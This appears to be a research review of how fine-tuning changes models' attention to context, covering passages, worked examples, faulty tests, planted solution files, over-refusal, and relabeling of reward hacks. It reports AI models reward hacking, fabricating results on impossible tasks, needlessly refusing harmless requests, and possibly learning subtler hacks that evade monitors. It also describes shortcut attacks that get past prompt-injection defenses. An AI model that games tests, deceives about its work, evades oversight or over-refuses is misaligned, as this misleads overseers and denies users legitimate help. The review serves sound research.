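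They then tried to correct the bias directly. In one head per layer, they multiplied the attention on everything except the user's text by a factor below 1, then rescaled the total to 1. With a factor of 0.5, a head that gives the user's text 40% of its attention would give it 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%. In Llama-2-13B, this raised recall from 92.1% to 93.8%, about half of the improvement from removing the template. The score on DROP, a test that requires arithmetic on facts from a passage, fell from 46.2 to 45.8. Attention seems to be part of the bias, but adjusting it by hand is a crude way to correct it.

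### Marking the answers that use the prompt

Training answers that barely rely on the user's text are the suspected cause of this bias. To count them, *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* gives every answer a context-dependency score. For each token of the answer, it takes the largest share of attention that any head in one middle layer gives to the user's text, then averages these shares over the answer. The attention values come from a small model that had already trained on one of the datasets.

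With a cutoff of 0.6, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% of those in UltraChat and 23% of those in WizardLM counted as context-dependent. With a cutoff of 0.5, the figures would be 14%, 22% and 34%.

The researchers then added a new token to the prompts above the cutoff and fine-tuned three models on each dataset. At test time, a user can add the same token to ask for an answer that draws on the supplied text. Retrieval rose from 34% to 70% for Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, and from 74% to 93% for the version trained on WizardLM. SQuAD scores rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

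Adding the token is a deliberate use of conditionalization. An ordinary dataset mixes answers that use the prompt with answers that do not, and the model learns a compromise between them. Marking one group with the token lets the model learn a separate habit for each. The evaluations added the token to every test prompt, so they do not show how the model behaves when a user leaves it out. It could then be less attentive to the prompt than a model that had learned the compromise.

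The token can also become associated with other traits of the marked examples. On MT-Bench, a test of general assistance, three of the nine models got worse, and Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. The paper suggests that a small marked group with an unusual style makes this more likely.

### Random, similar and mixed examples

A prompt can also supply worked examples. Pretrained models are good at using these, an ability called in-context learning, but fine-tuning on questions without examples often weakens it, so developers sometimes include examples in the training prompts. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) found that the result depends on how the examples relate to the question.

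They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate from English into four languages, to write database queries, and to turn requests in three languages into structured commands. Each training prompt held up to five solved examples, which they chose in one of three ways:

- Random examples had no particular connection to the question.
- Similar examples were the closest matches in the dataset.
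- Contrastive training used a mixture. Some prompts had only random examples, some had only similar ones, and some had one example that was likely to be similar among random ones. A share of the prompts also contained a paraphrase of the question with its correct answer.

The researchers then varied how closely the examples in the test prompts resembled the question. Models trained with random examples in their prompts gained almost nothing as the test examples became more relevant. When the test examples closely matched the question, these models did worse than models trained with no examples in their prompts.

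This is a good test of whether an irrelevant feature affects training differently from an absent one. Random examples are visible in the prompt, but which ones appear has almost no bearing on the particular answer. As with the shuffled length instructions, the models learned to discount them. Leaving the examples out did less harm, which matches the earlier contrast with response tuning, where the instruction is missing altogether. The comparison also avoids a weakness of the length experiments, because none of these training answers contradicted the prompt or came from a different prompt.

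Training with similar examples caused a different problem. In translation, models trained this way used close matches well but did worst of all the fine-tuned models when the test examples were unrelated. During training they could usually rely on a similar example's answer, so they had less need to learn the task itself. Contrastive training did well or competitively whether the examples were close matches, unrelated or in between. In the database task, training with similar examples did not have this weakness, apparently because the pool of examples was so small that even the closest matches were often nearly random.

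### Three probes

Malu and colleagues used three measurements during training to find out what the models had learned.

The in-weights probe compares a model's answer to a question when it is given no examples with its answer when it is given random ones. If the two answers are alike, the model relies on what is stored in its parameters and isn't distracted by the examples. The score measures stability, not correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer twice also scores well.

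The in-context probe places a paraphrase of the question, with the right answer, among random examples. It compares the model's answer with every answer in the prompt and gives more weight to those whose questions resemble the one asked. Suppose the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and four other examples have 0.1 each. If the model's answer matches the paraphrase's answer exactly and has a similarity of 0.2 to the rest, the score is

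(0.9 × 1 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.2) / 1.3 = 0.75

The copying probe uses the same examples but shuffles their answers so that every question is paired with a wrong one. A model that copies the answer given for the most similar question will repeat the wrong answer paired with the paraphrase. A model that copies without comparing questions may repeat any of the answers. The score is the highest similarity between the model's answer and any answer other than the one paired with the paraphrase.

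With random examples, the in-weights score rose during training and the in-context score fell steadily. With similar examples, the in-context score held up, but the in-weights score was lower and the copying score higher than with the other methods. Contrastive training preserved both kinds of learning and reduced copying.

In the last two probes, the right answer is somewhere in the prompt, so a model that solves the task from memory can score well without using the examples. This flaw doesn't seem to explain the main results, because models trained with random examples relied most on memory, yet their scores on both probes fell. The shuffled prompts are also unlike anything in training or normal use, and Malu and colleagues treat that probe as a stress test.

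As expected, removing the paraphrases from the mixture made models do worse when a test example was very close to the question, and removing the similar dataset examples made them do worse when the similarity was moderate. Models seem to need training prompts with examples of varying relevance to learn to use the relevant ones.

### Training with and without passages

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, isolated the effect of supplying passages at all. They took 29,000 instructions and answers and trained two versions of each of three base models. One version saw relevant passages placed before the sentences they support, and the other saw no passages. Both learned to predict only the answers. The table gives the accuracy of each version when the test prompts did contain a passage, as an average over eleven datasets and on one dataset where the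 passage conflicts with common knowledge:

| Base model | Average, trained without passages | Average, trained with passages | Conflicts, trained without | Conflicts, trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The advantage is largest where the model's memory gives the wrong answer. The version trained with passages attended more to the passage than to anything else in its input for 60.6% of the tokens it generated. The other version did so for 23.6% and attended mainly to its own earlier words. Supplying a passage also changed the first version's internal activity much more than the other's.

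These comparisons are between two trained models, so they don't show that training without passages reduced a model's reliance on context below its starting level. They are also consistent with Goyal and colleagues' finding that reliance can fall even when every training example has a context. A model trained with passages can end up relying on context more than one trained without them, but less than it did halfway through its own training.

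The benefit carried over to images. Lee and colleagues gave both versions the same further training to describe pictures. The version that had learned from text passages scored higher on most tests of whether a description matches the picture, although one of the hallucination measures gave mixed results. A habit of using the input, learned from text, therefore extended to images, but this comparison doesn't show whether a habit of ignoring the input spreads as far.

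### The opposite mistake

Models trained with passages did worse when the test prompt had none. To find out why, Lee and colleagues also trained models on false answers, with and without passages that supported them. The models trained without passages memorized the false answers more strongly and lost more of their earlier knowledge. A passage reduces the need to store the answer because the model can draw on the passage instead.

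Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, studied this drawback in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Every training prompt contained eight documents, and none, four or all eight came from the question's subject area. Models trained with more documents from that area learned to depend on documents but not to judge them. They answered better when the test documents supported the right answer, but they answered worse without documents and made more mistakes when the documents supported a wrong answer.

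Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained on relevant documents while updating only one part of the network. Updating only the attention modules made the models more dependent on the documents, whether helpful or misleading. Updating only the feed-forward layers, which research often links to stored knowledge, made the models better at answering without documents and less easily misled. This fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that updating only the parts of the attention modules that determine where attention goes increased reliance on the context in some of their conflict tests, but somewhat lowered benchmark scores.

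A model can learn to rely more on a supplied passage and still neglect the user's instructions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early assistant model, on tasks whose answers depend on a passage. The model's answers became more faithful to the passages, but its instruction-following scores dropped by 37.9%. Shorter answers could explain some of the drop, although scores also fell among answers of similar length.

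A developer who wants both skills can mix the two kinds of data. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, an even split gave the best balance in a single model. Training two models and choosing between them based on whether the prompt had a passage did slightly better, averaging 56.7 against 55.6. That approach relies on the passage being useful whenever one is present, so it would not help with the misleading documents that Uzunoglu and colleagues tested.

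### From small models to frontier models

Most of these models have between 1 and 27 billion parameters, and many are several generations old. Lee and colleagues found a similar trend in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, using a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. There is little evidence for larger models. Goyal and colleagues give two examples from 2024 in which GPT-4o and o1-mini answered from memory although the user had told them to rely on an altered article. These examples show that such failures happened, but not how often or whether instruction tuning caused them.

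The problem could be worse for larger models. A model that has memorized more facts can answer more of its training questions without the passage, so fewer examples in the same dataset require reading it. Training would then teach a large model less about using the passages than it would teach a small one, even if annotators wrote equally careful answers for both.

The measured effects of model size are mixed. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues examined two families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were better at ignoring false claims in their context but worse at ignoring irrelevant words. Ignoring a false claim counts as low context reliance on the measure Goyal and colleagues use, but a user who has pasted in an unreliable document might want the model to do that. A drop on a conflict test is therefore not always a fault, though it clearly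 is when the user has asked for an answer from the document alone.

The choice of data may matter more than size. Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B found the hidden sentence in every retrieval test that allowed a direct comparison, while the same base model trained on ShareGPT scored 90%. Goyal and colleagues' analysis also predicts a smaller fall when many training tasks depend on things a model can't have memorized, such as a company's private files or the error messages from a program it has just run. Developers who train agents have reason to use many such tasks.

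None of these studies tracked how a frontier model's reliance on context changed during training, and the retrieval study left out the strongest closed models because their pretrained versions are not available for comparison. A developer with access to the training checkpoints could easily repeat the main test by changing one fact in a supplied passage and checking whether the answer changes with it.

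## Attention to loopholes, warnings and other facts of the situation

A model is meant to use a passage supplied with a question, but a prompt can also contain relevant facts that nobody has pointed out. For example, one of the tests may be wrong, a tool may have stopped working, or a stray file may contain the answers. Situational attentiveness means noticing such facts and taking them into account. The worry that training could weaken this attentiveness arose in the forum discussion of recontextualization, in response to a specific proposal.

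### Moving old solutions into a new environment

The proposal was to collect a model's solutions in a coding environment with no way to cheat, then add a loophole to the environment and train the model on the old solutions. The loophole could be, for example, a wrong test or tests the model is allowed to see.

A deployed model is more likely to hack because it finds an opportunity than because somebody told it to, so it makes sense to train on the opportunity itself. The reader who made the proposal also hoped that the benefit would survive longer training runs. If the model passes up realistic opportunities that the developer worked hard to create, it may really have become less inclined to hack. A reply added that the method needs no reward or monitor, so there is no detector the model could learn to evade. The first environment only has to be harder to cheat in than the second.

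The practical objections are that an environment is harder to edit than a sentence, and that the developer can't be sure the original environment was sound. The added loopholes also have to look realistic and tempt a model that would not otherwise cheat. Some misbehavior, such as lying, needs no loophole. It is also unclear whether the method would work better than leaving the model in the flawed environment and penalizing it for cheating.

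Agents that work in many steps add a complication, because the record of a run includes the output of each command. Suppose the developer adds a file of answers to the project folder. If the recorded directory listings don't show the file, the loophole isn't in the training text, and the example is an ordinary one. If the listings do show it, the model trains on a run in which the file is listed but the agent's next command is what it would have been without the file.

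### Two answers to a faulty test

Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The prompt includes three tests, with expected answers of "yes" for 2024, "no" for 2023 and "yes" for 1900. The last test is wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

One completion contains only a correct function. Another has the same function followed by a note: "The test for 1900 is wrong. I followed the calendar rule, so my function fails that test." Neither exploits the error, and a grader that only runs the code would give them the same score.

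Several rules would produce the silent completion. The model could check the tests and decline to exploit the wrong one, skip the tests, or spot the error and keep quiet. The training data don't distinguish between these rules, but training on them makes the model less likely to report errors. If the model used to mention such errors in 30% of its answers, the part of the loss that comes from omitting the mention starts at −log 0.7, or 0.36, and reaches zero when the model never mentions them.

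The completion with the note about the faulty test is hard to predict without reading the tests. If the error is equally likely to be in any of the three tests, a model that always announces a faulty test without reading them will name the right one a third of the time, and its loss will be log 3, or 1.10 nats, per answer. A model that checks the tests will have almost no loss on this choice. But if every training task contains a faulty test, the model could also learn to find fault with sound ones.

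The proposed method can only supply completions that don't mention errors in the tests, because the model wrote its solutions when there was no error to report. If the completions include the model's reasoning, that won't mention errors either, and the model will learn to reason without considering the tests. The developer may partly want this, since learning to reason about the tests seems to have made GPT-4o-mini hack more, even though its training solutions were honest. A model that never thinks about the tests should hack less, but it also can't warn its user that one of them is wrong.

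No published study appears to have trained a model on such rewritten environments and measured what it notices afterward. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) comes closest. It describes a reinforcement learning environment of 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. A model can cheat by, for example, ending the program before any test runs, and the system prompt hints at the tricks. The researchers also built a copy with every loophole patched and trained models on it for comparison. Pairing solutions from the patched copy with prompts from the vulnerable one would carry out the proposal, but they did not do this.

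### Three kinds of inattention

When a model says nothing about a faulty test, it may have failed to notice the fault, or it may have noticed and not said so. It can also notice a problem, even write about it in its reasoning, and then carry on as though nothing were wrong. Different measurements identify these failures:

| Failure | What a tester would find |
|---|---|
| Not noticing | Correcting the test changes neither the answer nor the reasoning, and the model's internal activity carries no sign of the fault |
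| Noticing without saying so | The text never mentions the fault, but correcting the test changes the solution, or a classifier can detect the fault from the model's internal activity |
| Noticing without acting | The reasoning mentions the fault, but the final answer takes no account of it |

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses the kind of test in the middle row. It trains models on mathematics problems with the answer hidden in the prompt, then removes the hint or replaces it with a wrong one. A model that had silently copied the hint then fails. This kind of test reveals a loophole that the model uses, but it can't distinguish a model that saw the loophole and declined it from one that never noticed, because both behave the same with or without the loophole. To tell them apart, the tester has to look inside the model or ask it whether anything was wrong. Asking is an imperfect check,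 since the question itself may cause the model to notice.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed a complete solution in the agent's environment and measured separately how often the agent found it and how often it used it. The solution was available either as a file called solution.sh or through a command described as returning it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models came across the file in 79% to 81% of runs and opened, ran or otherwise referred to it in 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the command's description in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%. In a test on software repairs, even naming the file with an instruction to read the solution first made no difference.

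An honest agent might have left the solution alone on purpose. To check, the researchers had another model read the agent's reasoning over the three turns after each discovery. The table covers runs in which the agent saw the solution but didn't use it:

| Model and benchmark | Never mentioned it | Mentioned it, did nothing | Preferred its own approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | 50.0% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
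| gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | 78.3% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-Bench | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | 75.7% | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| GLM-4.7, AppWorld | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GLM-4.7, SWE-Bench | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The agents never expressed suspicion that the solution was a trap. The middle column shows cases where they noticed the solution but didn't act on it. The first column could reflect either of the other two failures, because written reasoning doesn't show everything that a model registers. Another result suggests that the information was often available to the model. When the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b just as it found the solution and asked whether anything it had seen might be relevant, its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%.

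Engländer and colleagues also argue that narrow fine-tuning makes agents less curious. They trained copies of Cohere's Command A Reasoning either on AppWorld tasks or on a broader range of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained model used the solution at least once in ten attempts on 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the broadly trained model. On Terminal-Bench, the narrowly trained model used the solution in 41% of runs, compared with 50% for the other model. It also found the solution less often in that test, but both models used the solution about 63% of the time once they had found it. The narrowly trained model therefore explored less on Terminal-Bench but was no more likely to ignore what it found. Both models had been fine-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show whether either became less attentive than it was before fine-tuning.

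Their explanation resembles the worry about oblivious completions. In the successful runs that agents learn from, each command returns roughly what the agent was looking for, and nothing unexpected changes the plan. The model learns to fetch information but gets no practice using information it did not ask for. The researchers tried to correct this by selecting runs that began with curious steps, removing and restoring files halfway through a task, and inserting disruptions that the agent had to recover from. None of these changes made agents use the solutions more.

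The evidence that models notice a problem without acting on it is better in mathematics. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models competition problems made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" in such cases, but the models did so only 17% to 54% of the time. In some of the failed attempts, the model kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. When the researchers interrupted these attempts and demanded an answer, the model could correctly reply that it didn't know in more than half of them.

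They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most of these could tell solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy, even though the models usually went on to answer. When asked why a problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason, but this is weaker evidence because the question already stated that something was wrong.

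### Shortcuts in place of the speaker's role

Developers deliberately train models to ignore some of what they read. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants commands in text the model has to process, such as a web page or an email. The usual defense is to fine-tune the model on examples in which it follows the system prompt and treats everything else as data. This works as intended only if the model attends to the role of each piece of text, meaning whether it came from the developer or someone else.

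Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on data of this kind. They gave it a system prompt that required it to refuse certain requests, and added an order to ignore that restriction. When the order was in the user's message, the model refused 99.8% of the time, compared with 100% before fine-tuning. When the order was in the system prompt, where the developer has the authority to lift the restriction, it refused 99.2% of the time, compared with 74% before fine-tuning. The training had therefore made the model less sensitive to who gave the order.

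To find out what such models learn, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples without any attacks. In each one, the user's message could be read as either data or a request. For example, the system prompt asks the model to classify questions as factual, opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The right completion is "Hypothetical", because the developer wants the model to ignore the request to discuss the question.

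The trained model resisted between 33% and 90% of the attacks in four test sets, up from at most 10% before training. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, its answers hardly changed. It had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as classifying or checking grammar, wherever they appeared. An attacker could therefore succeed by asking it to check the grammar of the sentence "Access Granted".

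Training on swapped examples as well raised resistance to between 72% and 96%, but it taught the model to obey whatever came first. Adding a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the developer's instruction cut the model's resistance to one simple attack from 100% to below 50%. Adding blank filler had a similar effect, as did leaving the words unchanged and altering only the position numbers that mark each token's place. The researchers reduced the problem by widening the gap between the position numbers of the two roles. They expect that patching shortcuts one at a time with new data would only lead to further shortcuts.

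These models still responded to their prompts, but to the wrong features. Every training prompt contained the markers that separate the roles, and these would have been enough to predict the answers. But the type of task and its position also predicted the answers and, like the brake light, were easier to learn from.

Defenses meant for real use show similar faults. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign on prompts containing two harmless exam questions. Llama 3 with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90%, while the undefended model refused them 0.5% and 4% of the time. Attacks tend to come late in the prompt in the defense's training data, so the model had learned to reject late text. Adding one word common in attacks to a harmless prompt also raised refusals by up to 50%.

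### Alarming words and harmful outcomes

Safety training can produce a similar confusion between how a request sounds and what an answer would do. "How do I kill a Python process?" contains an alarming word but is an ordinary question about stopping a program. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes CB-Bench, a benchmark that varies how a request sounds separately from what an answer would do. Each request combines a background sentence that sounds innocent or suspicious with a question whose answer is harmless or dangerous. The benchmark has 150 groups of requests, each covering all four combinations.

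None of the 12 models tested did well on both mismatched combinations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 18% of the dangerous questions with innocent backgrounds but refused 65% of the harmless ones with suspicious backgrounds. A reasoning model built on a similar Llama model answered 84% and refused 9%. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 4,000 safety examples, in three versions:

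| Training | Dangerous question, innocent background: answered | Harmless question, suspicious background: refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% |
| Safe answers without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% |
| Safe answers with reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% |
| Safe answers with reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% |

All three versions made the model safer and at least doubled its needless refusals. Either greater sensitivity to alarming words or a general rise in caution could explain both changes. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests with alarming words, the same three models complied slightly more often than before. With Mistral-7B, compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 42% after training without reasoning but only to 68% after training with reasoning about consequences.

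Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the Qwen models' internal activations, using requests whose wording and consequences agreed, then applied it to requests where they didn't. In the middle layers, it separated dangerous from harmless questions almost perfectly. The information was therefore present in the models but did not control their answers.

A stock refusal is the same text whatever the request, so a model can learn to produce it in response to any cue that usually goes with harmful requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, for example, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked the company's o3 model for the same details about igniting a firework composition in two wordings. The model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

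Their alternative grades the content of the model's answer, not just whether it refused. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer may score 1 for helpfulness, but it scores 0 for safety and so earns nothing. A bare refusal earns little because it is unhelpful, while general guidance that stays within the rules can earn most of the reward. To do well, the model has to work out what its answer would enable. In a comparison that changed only the safety training, this method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and kept safety about the same elsewhere. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. These averages don't show whether the model now treats two wordings of the same question alike.

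### Training on tasks that cannot be done

In the tasks OpenAI used to make GPT-5 more honest, a fault in the environment determines the right answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove (such as missing network access), tasks in which web tools were disabled or returned errors, and requests from which OpenAI had deleted something essential. Earlier models often invented results in such situations. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete the task.

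The system card compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers, questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

The gains are largest on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. The gain is much smaller in the last row, which comes from AbstentionBench and covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. OpenAI also had a monitor read the models' reasoning in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. About a fifth of such flags are false alarms, judging by an internal test set. OpenAI repeated the deception tests on a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

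GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides this training, so comparing them can't show how much the impossible tasks contributed. The tests also don't distinguish between the three kinds of inattention. A model that answers a question about a missing image may not have noticed that the image was missing, or it may have known and made up an answer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran a smaller controlled experiment in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used reinforcement learning to train four models on mathematics problems, and each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. When every training problem was solvable, that reply never earned a reward, and the models largely stopped giving it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in one test set before training and 8% afterward. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues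 (2025) similarly found in their *AbstentionBench* paper that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

None of the training problems in that condition had a flaw, yet training on them was enough to make the model less willing to report that something is wrong. Completions that ignore a visible flaw might do more damage, but Shi and colleagues did not test that.

After training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, the same model declined 85% of the problems in that test set. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 85%, compared with 90% after training on solvable problems alone. Three of the four models improved this much, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, changed substantially only when 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

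The effect also extended to factual questions that have no answer, such as where all the aliens are. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer these 99% of the time, compared with 9% when it was trained only on solvable problems. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable questions were mathematical, so the model might instead have learned to say "I don't know" to anything that did not look like a solvable mathematics problem. Testing it on ordinary factual questions would have distinguished between these explanations.

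## Restoring the link between prompt and answer

Including unanswerable problems in the training data helped in Shi and colleagues' experiment because some answers then depended on whether the problem could be solved. A developer can restore this dependence by rewriting prompts to fit the answers or by adding data in which a neglected feature of the prompt determines the right answer.

### Fitting the prompt to the answer

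Researchers in reinforcement learning call the first approach hindsight relabeling. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a hockey shot that passes to the right of the net. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss, but the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The method therefore stores each attempt both with the goal the agent was pursuing and with a goal it reached.

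In one test, an agent had to turn a random string of bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time, with no feedback on its progress until the strings matched. The algorithm could handle strings of up to 13 bits without relabeling and 50 with it. A simulated robot arm learned to push, slide and lift objects to chosen positions almost perfectly with relabeling, and failed at all three tasks without it.

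Relabeling an attempt with a new goal works because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. A puck hit the same way goes to the same place whatever the agent's goal was. The algorithm also recalculates the reward for the new goal, so a badly chosen goal makes the example uninformative rather than false. SFT has neither protection, because the words of an answer can refer to the old goal, and SFT treats every pair as a correct demonstration even if the new prompt doesn't fit.

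*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models. A small early model, FLAN-T5-large, answered reasoning problems under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". When an answer was wrong, a script changed the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", and the model then trained on all the pairs. Average accuracy over twelve tasks rose from 27% to 68%, compared with 56% when the model trained only on its own correct answers and 64% after ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. More than half of the advantage over training only on its own correct answers came from two tasks that involve tracking objects as five or seven people swap them.

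They also added a loss that penalizes the model for giving an answer the same probability after different prompts:

−log [ p(answer | its own prompt) / sum of p(answer | prompt) over all prompts in the batch ]

With two prompts, the loss is log 2, or 0.69, whenever the model gives the answer the same probability after both, however high that probability is. If the probability is 0.6 after the answer's own prompt and 0.2 after the other, the loss is 0.29. But the prompts in a batch usually differ in their questions as well as their instructions, so a model could lower this loss by reading the question and still ignoring the instruction. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method without this term. Their scores count correct answers, so they also don't show whether the trained model would answer wrongly when told to.

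### A failed run with a new request

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels the failed runs of agents that operate websites. One model summarizes what the agent achieved and writes a request that the run would satisfy, and a different model checks the match. In one example, a user of the code-hosting site GitLab wanted a list, with labels, of their open issues that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent retrieved 11 open issues, filtered them to the 8 updated within 30 days, and reported 8 open issues, none of them stale. The new request asks for all open issues assigned to the user, with labels and dates. Both models accepted it because the run had retrieved 11 issues with those details.

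This pair fits better than the original, but some of the old goal remains. The agent still applies a date filter that the new request doesn't call for, and it reports 8 issues in its summary when the user now wants 11. By the same figures, three issues were stale, so the agent also misread its results, and that mistake stays in the training text.

The new request leaves out the condition that the agent had failed to meet. In Ding's other example, a search for a Michelin-starred restaurant becomes a search for the best-rated one. The answer then no longer contradicts its prompt, but the model gets no practice in meeting such conditions.

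The results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 new website tasks were:

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| Relabeling with random requests | 20.4% |
| Relabeling with fitted requests, no confidence filter | 22.3% |
| Relabeling with fitted requests, full method | 26.5% |

Pairing each run with a request that fit it added 6.1 points over using random requests, which supports restoring the link. Human raters judged 97.1% of the accepted matches valid, compared with 85% when Ding removed the confidence filter. But even training with random requests gave a better result than training on successful runs alone, so some of the benefit probably came from training on more examples of how an agent works. The baseline with original requests was not a variation on the full method, so its low score may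 reflect more than the prompts.

A relabeled answer is still off-policy, since the model wrote it under a different instruction. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which relabels failed robot runs during training, corrects the updates for this mismatch. It also uses a separate query to check whether the robot completed the new instruction, and gives little or no reward if the label doesn't match what the robot did. In recontextualization, the developer also changes the instruction afterward, but chooses the new one without looking at what the model did.

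### Relabeling only what a monitor flags

In the discussion of recontextualization, a reader proposed combining the two methods. A monitor would flag answers for reward hacking, and the developer would change only those answers' prompts, adding an instruction to hack. Most of the data would then stay on-policy, and fewer honest answers would follow a request to cheat. A comment on *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?* raises a related concern that putting such requests before clean answers might weaken compliance with system prompts.

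Suppose that 200 of 1,000 training answers are hacks. In this invented example, a strict monitor catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest answers, while a more suspicious one catches 95% and wrongly flags 30%:

| Prompts that get the "hack" instruction | Hacks left under ordinary prompts | Honest answers that contradict their prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 of 1,000 | 0 |
| All | 0 | 800 |
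| Those flagged by the strict monitor | 60 of 820 | 40 |
| Those flagged by the suspicious monitor | 10 of 570 | 240 |

The main objection is that training still reinforces the hacks that remain under ordinary prompts. These are the hacks that are hardest for the monitor to detect, so the model could learn to hack more subtly. The recontextualization team raised this objection and suggested a low threshold for flagging, as with the suspicious monitor. If the developer can't build a reward that detects the misbehavior, a monitor may not detect it either.

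Discarding the flagged answers would leave as many hacks under ordinary prompts as relabeling them does, so relabeling is worth the trouble only if the model learns something useful from them. Its supporters hope that the model will associate hacking in general with the instruction, including the kinds of hacking the monitor misses. They also point out that relabeling, unlike a penalty, doesn't directly push the model from hacks the monitor can detect toward ones it can't. The team's first experiments with a monitor did not settle whether this works. Penalties remain a serious alternative. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares them with inoculation prompting, and the best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment where the model could not hack.

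A vague instruction may not be enough. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* trained a model on realistic reward hacks and found only one inoculation prompt that worked, which drew heavily on the prompt used to generate the data. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* argues that general inoculation prompts suit on-policy reinforcement learning, while SFT and recontextualization need specific ones. If so, a relabeler should describe what each flagged answer did, since it can read the answer first.

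*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a way to label the data without catching each bad answer. The label in the prompt identifies how the answer was evaluated, so the model can associate the faults of a weak evaluation with that label. The aim is for the model to behave well when the label indicates stronger oversight. So far, the evidence is two deliberately small experiments.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

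Relabeling makes each prompt fit its answer, but the resulting data may still lack examples in which changing one feature changes the right answer. Developers can supply them with counterfactual pairs, made by copying a prompt, changing a single feature, and obtaining the right answer to each version.

The leap-year task can be turned into such a pair. In one version, the test for 1900 wrongly expects "yes", and the right completion is a correct function with a note about the error. In the other, the test expects "no", and the right completion is the function alone. A model that ignores the tests can't predict which completion should include the note, so its loss on that choice is at least log 2 on average. Always reporting an error doesn't help, because half of the prompts contain none.

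This is an intervention in the imitation learning sense, because the developer sets the feature by hand, then asks the expert what to do. Changing the feature at random, as with the shuffled length instructions, is not enough unless someone also rewrites the answers to match.

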